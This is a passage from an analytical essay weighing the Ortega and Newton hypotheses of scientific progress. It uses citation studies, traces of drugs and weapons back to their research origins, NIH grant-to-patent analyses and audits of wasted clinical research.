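This problem is more serious than missing data, because their test can favour the Newton hypothesis in a world where the Ortega hypothesis is true. Suppose every breakthrough needs one famous theory and five routine measurements, while every ordinary paper needs only five routine measurements. Breakthrough papers will then cite top work more often than ordinary papers do, as the Newton hypothesis predicts. Yet the Ortega hypothesis would still be true, because there would be no breakthroughs without the routine measurements. It requires only that great work depend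 on ordinary work, not that great and ordinary papers cite the same kinds of work equally often.

### Influence that leaves no reference

All these tests assume that reference lists record what influenced a paper. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986) found that the bibliographies of the papers they examined recorded very little of that influence. A year later they used this finding to criticize the Coles' study.

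Reference lists can miss influence that passes through an intermediate paper. If an author builds on ten papers to write a new one, later authors may cite only the new paper, although they rely on all eleven. Some of the ten may then look unused. Some authors also leave out their sources altogether. Nintil gives the example of Einstein, whose early papers formally cited nobody, although people knew that Mach and Planck had influenced him.

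Whether this helps the Ortega hypothesis depends on whose influence is unlisted. Suppose reference lists record only a third of what influences physicists. Then for every 100 listed influences, 60 of which come from the top nine departments, another 200 are unlisted. If all physicists contribute equally to the unlisted influences, 42 of them come from the top nine departments, and those departments' share of all influence falls from 60% to 34%. That is still more than their 21% share of physicists, but most of the influence then comes from physicists elsewhere. If the unlisted influences follow the same pattern as the listed ones, the share stays at 60%.

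Nintil expects uncited influence to be even more unequally distributed than citations, because people stop citing the most famous work. Few authors who mention PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, cite its inventors. Nintil concedes that this needs testing, but thinks that uncited influence, once common in science, is now very small compared with a paper's formal citations. It also accepts that the Coles' conclusion would fail if uncited influence was important and came from a wider range of people than the cited influence did, and if those people were hard to replace.

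The literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself sometimes fails to give credit. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, collected more than thirty articles that tested or discussed the hypothesis. Of the 26 that used the exact term, only 14 cited any of the Coles' works on it, although Jonathan Cole had coined the term. The missing credit here belonged to well-known scholars, as Nintil would expect.

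Some references also recorded influence that probably never occurred. Seven of the articles quoted Ortega as the Coles had, and six of these repeated the same three copying errors, which suggests that their authors had not opened his book. One writer miscited the book as *The Revolution of the Masses*, and a pair of later authors repeated the mistake in two papers. The second paper cited Ortega but not the Coles or the writer who had introduced the error.

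Defenders of citation analysis reacted differently to the criticism. Cole and Cole replied in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis: Milestone or millstone?* (1987). Hoerman and Nowicke report that W. E. Snizek called citations a "roughly valid" though imperfect measure and the criticism "vacuous and sophomoric", while the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman took the objection more seriously. She wrote that nobody knew how often authors cite an intermediary and omit the original source, or how this relates to the scientists' standing.

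Three decades later, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018) complained in *The mismeasure of science* that others had noted their criticisms but mostly disregarded them. They thought the main reason was that people want an easy, quantitative way to evaluate research.

### Luck and the Matthew effect

Even if the reference lists were complete, a small elite could dominate them without being much better than everyone else. Turner and Chubin (1976), in *Another Appraisal of Ortega, the Coles, and Science Policy*, proposed the Ecclesiastes hypothesis in response to the Coles. According to the blog Nintil, the hypothesis is that luck makes one of several similar scientists prominent, and prestige then adds to that prominence. Nintil finds it implausible that scientists differ so little in talent, given what is known about intelligence and creativity.

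Bornmann and colleagues counted their results against the Ecclesiastes hypothesis because they expected chance to produce no link between the impact of citing and cited papers. That would be right if luck affected each paper separately. But if early luck makes a group of scientists famous, and famous scientists read and cite one another, a strong link will appear even if their talents are ordinary. This might take little luck. In the simulations in *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation*, small differences in articles' initial exposure were enough to make some of them highly cited. Simulations can show only that such a process is possible, not that it explains the real elite.

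Cole and Cole had tried to rule out prestige as the explanation for citations by looking at Nobel laureates. Physicists who won the prize between 1955 and 1965 averaged 58 citations in the 1961 index, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. Recent winners averaged 42 and future winners 62, the opposite of what we would expect if the prize itself attracted citations. Cole and Cole concluded that the citations reflected the quality of the work. However, the two groups were different people, and the future winners may have been at the height of their influence in 1961.

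*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) tested the same idea much more carefully. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research organisation in the United States, appoints selected scientists as investigators, a position that brings both prestige and resources. The resources may improve a scientist's later papers, so the study looked only at articles that the winners had published before their appointment. It paired each article with a very similar one by a close contender who had not won. The articles in each pair had almost the same citation trend before the appointment, so any later difference should be due to the winner's new status.

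The appointment increased citations, but the effect was small and short-lived. Articles received 12% more citations than expected, according to an MIT account reprinted in Research Tools Box's *How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity* (2015). Most of the gain went to articles published in the year before the appointment. Nintil puts their gain at three extra citations each, falling to one after ten years. Older articles hardly changed. The effect was larger for winners who had been less prominent and where readers had less other evidence of an article's quality, for example if it was in a low-impact journal or a new area of science. When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of the article, the effect looked much bigger, which is a reason to distrust earlier estimates.

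A 12% gain is far too small to explain the differences between scientists by itself. A paper would need about 29 such gains, compounded, to reach 26 times the typical citation count through them alone.

But this test covers only part of the Matthew effect. Everyone in it was already a strong candidate for one of the most selective appointments in biomedicine, so it cannot show what happens to an unknown researcher whose work goes unread. By design, it also leaves out the money and students that come with fame. The sociologist Robert Merton, who described the Matthew effect, thought this extra support helps well-known scientists do better work, so two scientists who began as equals could end up producing work of different quality. In that case the elite would deserve its citations, but its members could have been different people.

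### How much a typical reference influences the author

The MacRobertses' criticism concerned works that influence a paper but aren't cited. The opposite problem, works that are cited but didn't influence the paper, is easier to study because researchers can usually still be asked about their references. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 works they had cited in papers from 2015. Each researcher rated two of their references on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project).

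About 54% of the references scored 1 or 2, meaning they had at most a minor influence, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Authors had usually found the ones that mattered early in the project. They had found 58% of all their references before the project or in its early stages, and knew these works better than the ones they found while writing or during peer review. Authors were more likely to find highly cited papers early, and more likely to learn of them through a colleague or a talk.

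Highly cited papers also had more influence per citation, on average. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence (a score of 4 or 5) was 6.2% if it had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. These estimates compare references within the same author's paper, so they do not depend on some authors scoring more generously than others. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that raw citation counts understate the elite's influence, which undermines the Ortega hypothesis. They say that a paper with 1,000 citations is likely to be much more influential than 100 papers with 10 citations each.

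We can use their estimates to calculate how much more. Interpolating between them gives a reference with 10 citations about an 8.5% chance of having had a major influence. The famous paper would therefore have a major influence on about 156 later papers, and the hundred obscure papers would together have one on about 85, which is more than a third of the total. If we apply the same slope to the lognormal curve with a log-variance of 1.3, the top tenth of papers has 44% of the citations but about half of the major influences, and the bottom half's share falls from 13% to about 10%. The correction favours the Newton hypothesis, but it is modest, and most of the inequality was already in the citation counts.

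Only about 15% of the 63,049 authors invited to take the survey reached its last page, and it could not capture influences that authors never cited. A low score does not mean a reference was replaceable or useless, since a paper may supply an essential number without changing a project's design.

The most informative part of the survey is an experiment in which Teplitskiy and colleagues randomly chose about 15% of the forms to display how many citations the reference had and how it ranked in its field. Respondents who saw a low count rated the work lower in overall quality, significance, novelty and generalisability. High counts made no substantial difference. Respondents had already cited these works and probably knew some of the counts, so the effect on a first-time reader may be larger. Duede (2022), who co-wrote the survey, later warned that citation counts lead people to undervalue papers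 with few citations.

This is better evidence for a status effect among ordinary papers than Azoulay and colleagues' study, which concerned scientists who were already prominent. It also limits the survey's support for the Newton hypothesis. Authors who did not see the counts perceived only small differences in quality between highly and lightly cited references. If they were right, some highly cited papers have functional equivalents too, meaning other papers, almost as good, that would have guided later researchers nearly as well if they had attracted attention first. Cole and Cole thought the elite would be much harder to replace than the people it cites, but they could not tell how much harder from their reference lists.

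## Tracing medicines back to the research behind them

Studies of reference lists use citations both to measure a paper's importance and to identify the work it drew on. Other researchers start from something whose value few people dispute, such as a drug that keeps patients alive. They list the discoveries the drug relied on, then the earlier discoveries behind those, and so on until they decide to stop. Then they count the scientists, papers or grants behind the listed discoveries.

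A map with thousands of people, most of them obscure, seems to support the Ortega hypothesis. But the count depends on where the mapmakers stop tracing, and a discovery can appear on the map even if the drug could have been developed without it.

### Weapons, contraceptives and heart surgery

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense made one of the first large attempts to trace technology back to its origins. For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had not used, and traced each novelty back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They documented 710 of these novelties, which they called "events". In most systems they found 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945.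 According to the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), much better weapons came from skilfully combining many advances.

A count of events gives the transistor the same weight as a slightly better battery, so this result supports Ortega's picture of science less than it seems to. The Hindsight teams knew that events differed in importance, and they singled out four groups of scientific events, one of which was transistor technology, that many of the systems relied on.

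They also found that the advances in a weapon were "synergistic rather than cumulative", which made it hard to say how much each was worth. If a missile needs 100 advances to fly, and nobody else could have supplied a missing one, then each advance has a marginal contribution equal to the missile's full value, and the 100 contributions add up to 100 times that value. So a funder can't find the value of a research programme by adding up such figures.

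Project Hindsight credited university research with very little. But its teams looked only at work done since 1945, and some of the basic research they traced had taken 20 years or more to reach a weapon. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES followed five innovations, including oral contraceptives and the video tape recorder, back as far as the 1850s. About 70% of the events it identified were research with no practical mission. The two studies disagree at least partly because TRACES looked further back.

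The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps brought the method to medicine in 1976 because they doubted that lessons from weapons research applied there. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), they asked physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and had specialists vote on a top ten. With the help of 144 consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery needed, among other things, blood typing, anticoagulants, asepsis and a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood. They examined about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 as essential. Of these, 41% had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% counted as basic research, which they defined as research that looks for the mechanism behind an effect.

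Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies but had to give up because they could not find a workable definition of "essential". A strict definition produced the same generic path for every advance, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to the clinic. With a looser definition, the map spread into statistics and engineering. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women likely to give birth prematurely helps their babies' lungs mature, but they adopted the treatment widely only after a meta-analysis combined the results of earlier trials. The statisticians who worked out how to combine trials therefore belong on the map too. If so, the map has no natural edge, and the number of people on it depends as much on how far the mapmaker keeps tracing as on how medicine advances.

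Grant and colleagues then replaced expert judgement with a rule. They collected every paper cited by recent articles on each of five advances, kept the most cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Only 2–21% of the research was basic. They caution against reading too much into this figure, and it isn't comparable with the earlier 62% because the methods were so different. The rule also can't be used to test the Ortega hypothesis, since it discards 95% of the cited papers at each step, including most of those by ordinary researchers.

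### Thousands of scientists behind two drugs

A later study, *From Scientific Discovery to Cures* (Williams, Lotia and colleagues, 2015), included all the researchers it found. The team traced the research behind two new drugs that they considered important enough to call cures. Ipilimumab releases the immune system to attack cancer, and ivacaftor treats people with a particular mutation that causes cystic fibrosis. The team started with the clinical trials and the application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. They collected the papers cited there and then the papers those cited.

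| | Ipilimumab | Ivacaftor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the network | 7,067 | 2,857 |
| Years of research | 104 | 59 |
| "Elite performers" | 15 | 33 |
| Elite as a share of all scientists | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the network for which the elite serve as hubs | 31% | 49% |

They identified the elite with two scores. One measured a scientist's influence within the network, based on how many papers the scientist had there and how often other papers cited those papers. The other measured how concentrated the scientist's papers were in this network rather than in comparable networks on related topics.

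Williams and colleagues conclude that future cures will depend on broad public support for the life sciences, and that narrowly targeted programmes are unlikely to be enough. In an announcement from the Gladstone Institutes, where they worked, Williams said that new treatments need both a broad base of knowledge and contributions from a few exceptional scientists. Supporters of either hypothesis could therefore cite their results.

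Neither half of the result is strong evidence, though. The method almost entirely determines the size of the network. Suppose the trials and the FDA application cite 50 papers, each of those cites 30 others, and every paper has four authors. Ignoring overlaps, the network would contain 1,550 papers and about 6,000 authors. One more step back would add 45,000 papers. A drug that failed in its final trial would have a network of about the same size, and so would most review articles.

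The elite's central position is also partly a result of how they were selected. Williams and colleagues picked scientists whose papers were heavily cited by other papers in the network, and such scientists will always be hubs. Cole and Cole had the same problem when they defined part of the physics elite by citations. For the thousands of other scientists, a paper two steps back may have supplied a crucial measurement or only a sentence of background. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, researchers rated more than half of their own references as having at most a minor influence. If the same is true of both steps here, fewer than a quarter of the papers two steps back had more than a minor influence at each step.

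### From grants forward to patents

All of these studies start from a success, so they cannot show how much research led nowhere. If two fields each produced one drug that relied on 100 papers, tracing the drugs back would give the same count for both, even if one field had published 200 papers and the other 20,000. Half of the first field's papers would have contributed to its drug, compared with 0.5% of the second's. To work out an average contribution, we need to know how much research there was in total.

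Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, therefore started from the research. They took 365,380 grants, almost all those awarded between 1980 and 2007 by the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of life-science research. Then they looked for two kinds of links to patents. In a direct link, the patent acknowledges the grant, usually because a university scientist with NIH money made the invention. In an indirect link, a company's patent cites a paper that came out of the grant.

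| Share of NIH grants linked to... | Direct link | Indirect link |
|---|---|---|
| any life science patent | 8.4% | 31% |
| a patent on a marketed drug | under 1% | 5% |

Some of the 95% of grants that Li and colleagues did not link to a drug may still have contributed to one. They followed only one step of citations, so if a grant led to a paper that influenced a second paper, and a company's patent cited only the second, the grant counts as unlinked. They could not observe what people learned while working on a grant. Newer grants had less time to collect links, which kept appearing for decades. NIH grants also pay for much research that was never likely to lead to a drug, such as work on surgery or prevention.

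Patent citations can also overstate the influence of research, because inventors cite papers to satisfy legal requirements and may list more than they used. Li and colleagues cite earlier surveys which found that patents' references to papers indicated the influence of public science better than older measures did, but they accept that some citations reflect no real influence.

It was also hard to tell from a grant's type whether it would lead to a patent. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others. Over a long enough period, the two groups had similar numbers of links per grant to marketed drugs.

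### The bottom 40% of NIH grants

These figures describe the average grant, and the marginal one might be much worse. Sampat's *Taking Stock* recounts that in 1963 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, told Congress that if the country spent enough on research it would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre". The NIH's annual budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million by 1965. If Bush was right, the NIH could have cancelled its least promising grants without losing much valuable research.

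Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined this possibility in *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?*, which *Science* published in 2025. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the NIH's budget by almost that much. (The funding delays that followed did much less harm than people had feared, according to Clinical Leader (2026).)

Expert reviewers score applications to the NIH, which uses the scores to set funding priorities. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, the four economists took the grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2007 and marked the 40% with the lowest priority as "at risk", meaning that a smaller NIH would probably not have funded them. *Study: Planned budget cuts would hurt drug development badly* points out that they assumed every NIH institute would have taken the same 40%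 cut. The economists then searched for links between the at-risk grants and the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. Small-molecule drugs are compact chemical compounds that patients often take as pills.

The table combines figures from MIT News and Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), except for the bottom middle cell, which comes from Briefly's *Study*, an excerpt from the same news article.

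| Type of link | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges a grant | 40 (7%) | 14 (2.5%) |
| A patent cites at least one paper from a grant | 331 (59.4%) | 286 (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of the citations are to such papers | just over 35% | 65 (11.7%) |

The headline result was that more than half of the drugs had a patent citing research that a smaller NIH would probably not have funded. Gleevec, a pill that turned a deadly leukaemia into a disease that many patients survive, was one of them. (Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* puts the share of drugs that would have lost a citation at 59.4%, but that is the share citing any NIH-funded paper.)

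The low-priority grants also led to important drugs. According to the abstract reprinted by Clancy in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, the economists found no evidence that drugs linked to at-risk grants were of lower quality. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025) reports that these drugs were no less valuable or impactful than the others.

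### How many links to expect by chance

A link between half of all drugs and the bottom 40% of grants sounds remarkable, but it may follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 40% of NIH-funded papers come from at-risk grants, and that inventors are as likely to cite these papers as any others. If a drug's patents cite one NIH-funded paper, the chance that it came from an at-risk grant is 40%. If they cite k such papers, the chance that none of them did is 0.6 multiplied by itself k times, so:

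chance of at least one at-risk link = 1 − 0.6^k

The economists found 331 drugs that cited NIH-funded papers, and 286 of them (86%) cited papers from at-risk grants. That is close to the 87% we would expect if each drug cited four NIH-funded papers (k = 4) and inventors found the low-priority grants as useful as the rest.

But other assumptions fit equally well. If inventors found at-risk research less useful, it would make up less than 40% of the NIH-funded papers they cited. The next table shows the expected share of drugs with at least one at-risk link for three values of that percentage.

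| NIH-funded papers cited per drug | 40% of them at risk | 20% at risk | 10% at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 88% |

If every drug cited 20 NIH-funded papers, a result of about 86% would mean that at-risk papers were cited only a quarter as often as their share of the papers would predict. So the headline figure alone can't show that the low-priority grants were as useful as the others.

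The earlier study by Li and colleagues suggests that some drugs cite far more than four NIH-funded papers. It linked 5% of 365,380 grants, or about 18,300, to patents on marketed drugs. Even if those patents covered a thousand drugs, the average drug would be linked to at least 18 grants, though the number of papers might be lower because one paper can acknowledge several grants. But a high average doesn't rule out equal usefulness, because citations to NIH research may be as unequal as other citations. If 23% of the 331 drugs cited a single NIH-funded paper and the rest cited dozens, the formula would again give 86% with an at-risk share of 40%.

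The direct links offer a cleaner comparison because a patent is less likely to acknowledge a long list of grants. Of the 40 drugs with a direct link, 14 (35%) had a patent that acknowledged an at-risk grant. That is close to the 40% we would expect if low-priority grants were about as likely as others to produce a drug patent. With only 40 drugs, though, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

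At-risk research made up at least a quarter of the citations for only 65 drugs, or 12%, compared with just over 35% for NIH research in general. But it is much harder for a part of the NIH's research to reach that threshold than for the whole. If 40% of the NIH-funded papers a drug cites are at risk, NIH-funded papers must make up about 62% of all its citations before the at-risk ones reach a quarter. This gap could therefore exist even if low-priority grants were no worse than the others.

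The comparison of quality has a similar weakness. The more NIH-funded papers a drug cites, the more likely it is to have at least one at-risk link. If drugs that cite more of these papers also tend to be more innovative, the comparison could make the low-priority grants look better than they were.

The numbers are consistent with the NIH's low-priority grants being about as useful to drug companies as its other grants, or with a moderate difference in quality. They are evidence against the bottom 40% being nearly worthless, because direct links to at-risk grants should then have been rare.

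### Whether the drugs needed the research

Even if low-priority grants led to as many links as the others, the drugs may have been possible without those grants. The economists themselves say that a patent can cite a study for many reasons, and that a citation does not prove the drug would have been impossible without the study. Good Science Project goes further than this evidence allows when it says that 12% of drugs "seem to depend substantially" on at-risk grants. A patent could cite a dozen at-risk papers that only describe the disease, and one that reports the molecule the drug must block.

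Brian Druker, who developed Gleevec, told Fierce Biotech that he could not have done so without earlier NIH-funded research. He mentioned the discovery of the abnormal protein that drives the leukaemia, along with chromosome banding, gene cloning, and the discovery of cancer genes and of kinases, the class of enzymes that includes the protein. His statement is good evidence that Gleevec needed several lines of research, but weaker evidence that it needed any single grant within them, because another laboratory might have made the same discovery somewhat later. But a 40% cut would also close many of the laboratories that might have made those discoveries instead. As with the Coles' replaceable physicists, the argument that others would do the work is much stronger for the loss of one grant than for the loss of many.

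The share of drugs linked to at-risk research can be much larger than the share that would be lost if that research were cut. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the effects of proposed laws, estimated that a 10% cut to the NIH's external preclinical research would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or two a year, as Common Dreams reported. Multiplying by four gives 18% for a 40% cut, which is about a third of the 51.4% of drugs with an at-risk link. This extrapolation is crude, because larger cuts may do disproportionate damage. Estimates of what extra money caused, which a later section covers, are more relevant to the marginal grant than either figure.

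The economists had reasons to think that their method missed some of the NIH's influence:

- It left out vaccines, gene therapies, medical devices and surgical techniques, which public research also helped to create.
- Their grant records ended in 2007, although later grants may have contributed to drugs approved by 2023.
- They followed only one step of citations, as in the 2017 study.
- A smaller NIH would have trained fewer scientists, and some of those scientists went on to develop drugs.

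The share of drugs linked to public research also depends heavily on what counts as a link. Counting direct acknowledgements gave 7% in this study. In *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, which covers approvals from 2010 to 2019, 10.9% of drugs had a patent from NIH-funded research. Counting citations in patents gave 59%. Fierce Biotech mentions a 2018 study that found NIH-funded research behind all 210 new drugs it examined. *Doubling Down*, a commentary on proposals to double the NIH's budget, accepts that nearly all drugs have some link to public research, but says we need to know how crucial the cited articles were before predicting what more money would achieve.

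The at-risk grants were also not ordinary research proposals, since the NIH had chosen them over many others. If it funded the best-scored quarter of applications, the bottom 40% of funded grants would lie between the 75th and 85th percentiles of all applications. The study therefore compares strong applications with even stronger ones. It has no data on people who never applied or on the applications the NIH rejected, which a larger budget would fund. If reviewers' scores are a poor guide to later success, which later sections examine, some of the rejected scientists might have done just as well, but drug patents cannot cite discoveries they didn't make for lack of a grant.

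## Audits of wasted biomedical research

Studies that trace a drug back to its origins can find only research that somebody used. Auditors of research waste instead start from a set of studies, used or not, and count how many have avoidable faults. Their best-known result is that about 85% of health research is wasted, though this figure measures something narrower than how much research is useless.

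Iain Chalmers, who helped establish the Cochrane Collaboration, and Paul Glasziou, a family doctor and professor of evidence-based medicine, published *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* in 2009. The Cochrane Collaboration produces systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the existing research on a question. The paper opens with a medical researcher who had myeloma, a blood cancer, and had to choose a treatment without the full results of four relevant trials. The investigators had presented preliminary findings at meetings years earlier but had still not published the rest.

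### The four stages

Chalmers and Glasziou described four stages at which a study can lose its value: the choice of question, the design, publication, and the written report.

Researchers often choose questions that matter little to patients. Over 80% of randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) on knee osteoarthritis tested drugs, but only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs. Patients and their doctors were more interested in physiotherapy, surgery, education and ways of coping. People with rheumatoid arthritis mostly named fatigue as their main problem, while researchers had assumed it was pain. Such evidence is scarce, however. Only nine of the 334 studies in one review compared what researchers wanted to investigate with what patients or their doctors wanted, and Chalmers and Glasziou did not estimate how much research is wasted at this stage.

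At the design stage, they estimated that more than half of studies ignored existing systematic reviews and that more than half did too little to prevent bias. They cite thin evidence for both figures. For the first, only 11 of 24 trial authors who answered a survey had known about the relevant reviews when they designed their trials. For the second, 18% of 234 trials from leading medical journals had inadequate allocation concealment, and another 26% were reported too unclearly to tell. Allocation concealment means that the person enrolling a patient cannot know which treatment the patient will get. Without it, a doctor might steer sicker patients away from the new drug and make it look better than it is. Even if all the unclear trials had inadequate concealment, the total would be 44%, which is still less than half.

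A review of 79 follow-up studies supports the publication figure. It found that only 53% of studies presented at meetings had been published in full after nine years. Studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published in full, mainly because of decisions by sponsors and researchers rather than rejections by journals. A doctor who reads every published trial of a treatment will therefore tend to overestimate its benefits.

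Finally, many published reports are hard to use. Only about 60% of trial reports described the treatment adequately, and researchers left out more than half of the outcomes they had planned to report. If a trial shows that dietary advice prevents heart attacks but the report does not explain what the advice was, doctors can't give it to their patients.

### The arithmetic behind 85%

In *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, Glasziou and Chalmers later set out the calculation. Of 100 studies, researchers publish 50, and 25 of those have reports that other people can use. About half of those 25, or 12.5, have no serious avoidable design flaws. The remaining 87.5 of the 100 failed at one of these stages, and they rounded this down to 85.

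As a formula, with p for the share of studies published, r for the share of published reports that are usable, and d for the share of usable reports that describe well-designed studies:

loss = 1 − p × r × d

Multiplying pass rates in this way gives a large total loss even when each stage works fairly well. If 80% of studies passed each of the three stages, 49% would still fail at least one.

Multiplying the losses also requires checking whether the same studies are lost at more than one step. Glasziou and Chalmers point out that the figures for poor reporting come from published studies, so the first two steps can be multiplied without any assumption. For the third, they assume that a well-designed study is no more likely to be published than a badly designed one. They think the real link is modest. If it were strong, more than half of the 25 usable reports would describe well-designed studies.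 If all 25 did, the loss would be 75%, so this assumption accounts for at most 12.5 percentage points of the estimate.

The publication rate is easier to check, because researchers now register many trials before they begin. Glasziou and Chalmers reviewed the newer evidence in *Can it really be true that 50% of research is unpublished?* (2017), a post on the BMJ website. In one study of 4,347 registered trials, 57% had appeared in journals, and 67% had reported results in a journal or elsewhere. An automated tool called TrialsTracker found no results for 45% of 29,377 trials.

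The TrialsTracker figure is probably much too high. In *The Trials Tracker and post-truth politics*, a statistician who blogs as StatsGuy searched by hand for 100 of the trials that the tool had listed as undisclosed. He found results for slightly more than half of them, many on company websites or in journal articles that the tool had missed. From this he estimated that at most about 21% of all the trials were undisclosed. Some of the missing trials were of little use to doctors. Of the 14 company drug trials whose results he could not find, four tested products that the companies had since dropped and three had fewer than 12 participants. But a result on a company's website is less useful than a full paper, because doctors and reviewers may never come across it.

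The design and reporting stages may also count some of the same flaws. When a report does not explain how the investigators concealed the allocation, we can be sure only that the report is incomplete. Counting this as a design flaw too assumes that they concealed it inadequately. The next table shows how the loss changes with these choices, starting from 100 studies.

| Assumption | Results available | Usable reports | Usable and well designed | Loss |
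|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasziou and Chalmers' figures | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| Every usable report describes a well-designed study | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| Results are available for 79% of studies | 79 | 39.5 | 19.8 | 80% |
| Only the 18% of trials with clearly inadequate concealment are badly designed | 50 | 25 | 20.5 | 79.5% |
| Both of the last two changes | 79 | 39.5 | 32.4 | 68% |

The table understates the flaws in places, since trials can have many design flaws besides poor concealment. The exact figure of 85% is fragile, but the conclusion that most trials have at least one avoidable fault is robust.

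### Faulty studies and worthless studies

A study can fail one of these standards and still have some value. For example, a trial that describes its treatment vaguely may still show that the treatment is dangerous. If faulty studies kept half of their potential value on average, an 87.5% failure rate would waste about 44% of the research's potential value.

A programme of trials may be well worth its cost even if most of them lead nowhere. Of 28 trials funded by the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, only six led to measurable improvements in health and four to lower costs, yet evaluators judged the programme as a whole highly cost-effective. Returns were again heavy-tailed, so the average trial was a good investment even though the typical one produced no measurable gain.

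Estimates of past returns on research also already reflect the waste. When economists count the drugs linked to NIH grants, they count the output of a system that was already losing results and running biased trials, so subtracting 85% from those returns would count the waste twice. Glasziou and Chalmers, who estimated the 85%, wrote in a postscript to their BMJ post that biomedical research was cost-effective despite the waste, and that the waste was no reason to cut research funding, as President Trump had recently proposed.

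Some of the loss is also reversible. Glasziou and Chalmers suggest that publishing old trials and filling in missing details might recover up to 75% of the waste. They seem to be adding the 50 unpublished studies in every 100 to the 25 with unusable reports. But nobody can redesign a finished trial, and on their figures about half of those 75 have design flaws. Recovering all 75 would raise the number of studies without serious faults from 12.5 to 50 out of 100.

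Researchers can recover some of the missing information, but not all. In work that Chalmers and Glasziou cite, they raised the share of trials with an adequate description of the treatment from 60% to 90% by checking references and contacting authors. Descriptions of non-drug treatments are harder to recover, and for 133 trials the share rose from 39% to 59%, according to *Waste in research all stages*, a set of slides by Glasziou (2016). Recovery also becomes less likely with time. If data disappear at 7% a year, the rate that Glasziou and Chalmers mention, about half are gone after ten years.

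It is unclear how far the estimate applies outside clinical trials, which make up only 2–3% of biomedical studies. When Chalmers and Glasziou wrote, over two-thirds of government and charitable spending on biomedical research in Britain went to basic research and less than 10% to evaluating treatments. They thought it reasonable to assume that other research had the same problems, and later said that the problems in preclinical research (laboratory and animal studies done before trials in people) appeared at least as great. But the main evidence on how many animal studies go unpublished is a survey in which researchers guessed that half did.

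The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out badly chosen questions. *The Lancet* returned to the subject in 2014 with a series of five papers, which covered the choice of questions and a further source of waste, rules and management that delay research out of proportion to its risks. Glasziou and Chalmers say these losses are harder to estimate, and they did not revise the 85%.

### Trials at high risk of bias

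Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable waste of research related to inadequate methods in clinical trials*, examined trials in Cochrane reviews to estimate how much simple changes could have improved them. In 142 trials with a high risk of bias, the most common fault was leaving some patients out of the analysis (35%). Others had not blinded patients who were rating their own symptoms (19%) or had handled missing data badly (15%). They judged that easy changes at the design stage would have made important improvements to 42% of trials with bias concerns. The analysis is easy to correct, but blinding is harder, because patients usually notice whether they have had surgery or physiotherapy.

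In *Tolerating bad health research*, Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how many trials are bad enough that we could have done without them. They randomly selected up to two recent reviews from each Cochrane clinical group and recorded how the reviewers had rated each trial's risk of bias. Of 1,640 trials, 62% had a high risk, 8% a low risk and 30% an unclear risk. The high-risk trials, which Pirosca and colleagues called bad, had more than 220,000 participants and cost between £726 million and £8 billion, depending on the assumed cost per participant.

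They also wrote that 88% of trial spending is wasted, but this does not confirm the 85%, because they reached it differently. They calculated costs from the number of participants, then added the 56% of participants who were in high-risk trials to the 32% in unclear ones. The 88% therefore counts every unclear trial as a complete loss, although a trial may be unclear only because its report omits a detail. It also leaves out almost all unpublished trials, because reviewers can assess only the trials they find.

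Hamilton, Arnold and Lilford (2023), in *Bad research is not all bad*, objected to the rating itself. Under Cochrane's rule, a high risk in one respect is enough to put the whole trial at high risk. Hamilton and colleagues examined four of the reviews in their own field, infection and public health, and found trials that had failed for reasons that hardly mattered or that nobody could have avoided:

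- Two trials tested changes to houses, such as screened doors, to prevent malaria. Reviewers marked them down partly because residents knew whether their houses had new doors.
- A trial of antibiotics for childhood pneumonia, with 1,199 children, failed because its statistician knew who had received the drug, though the doctors, patients and researchers did not.
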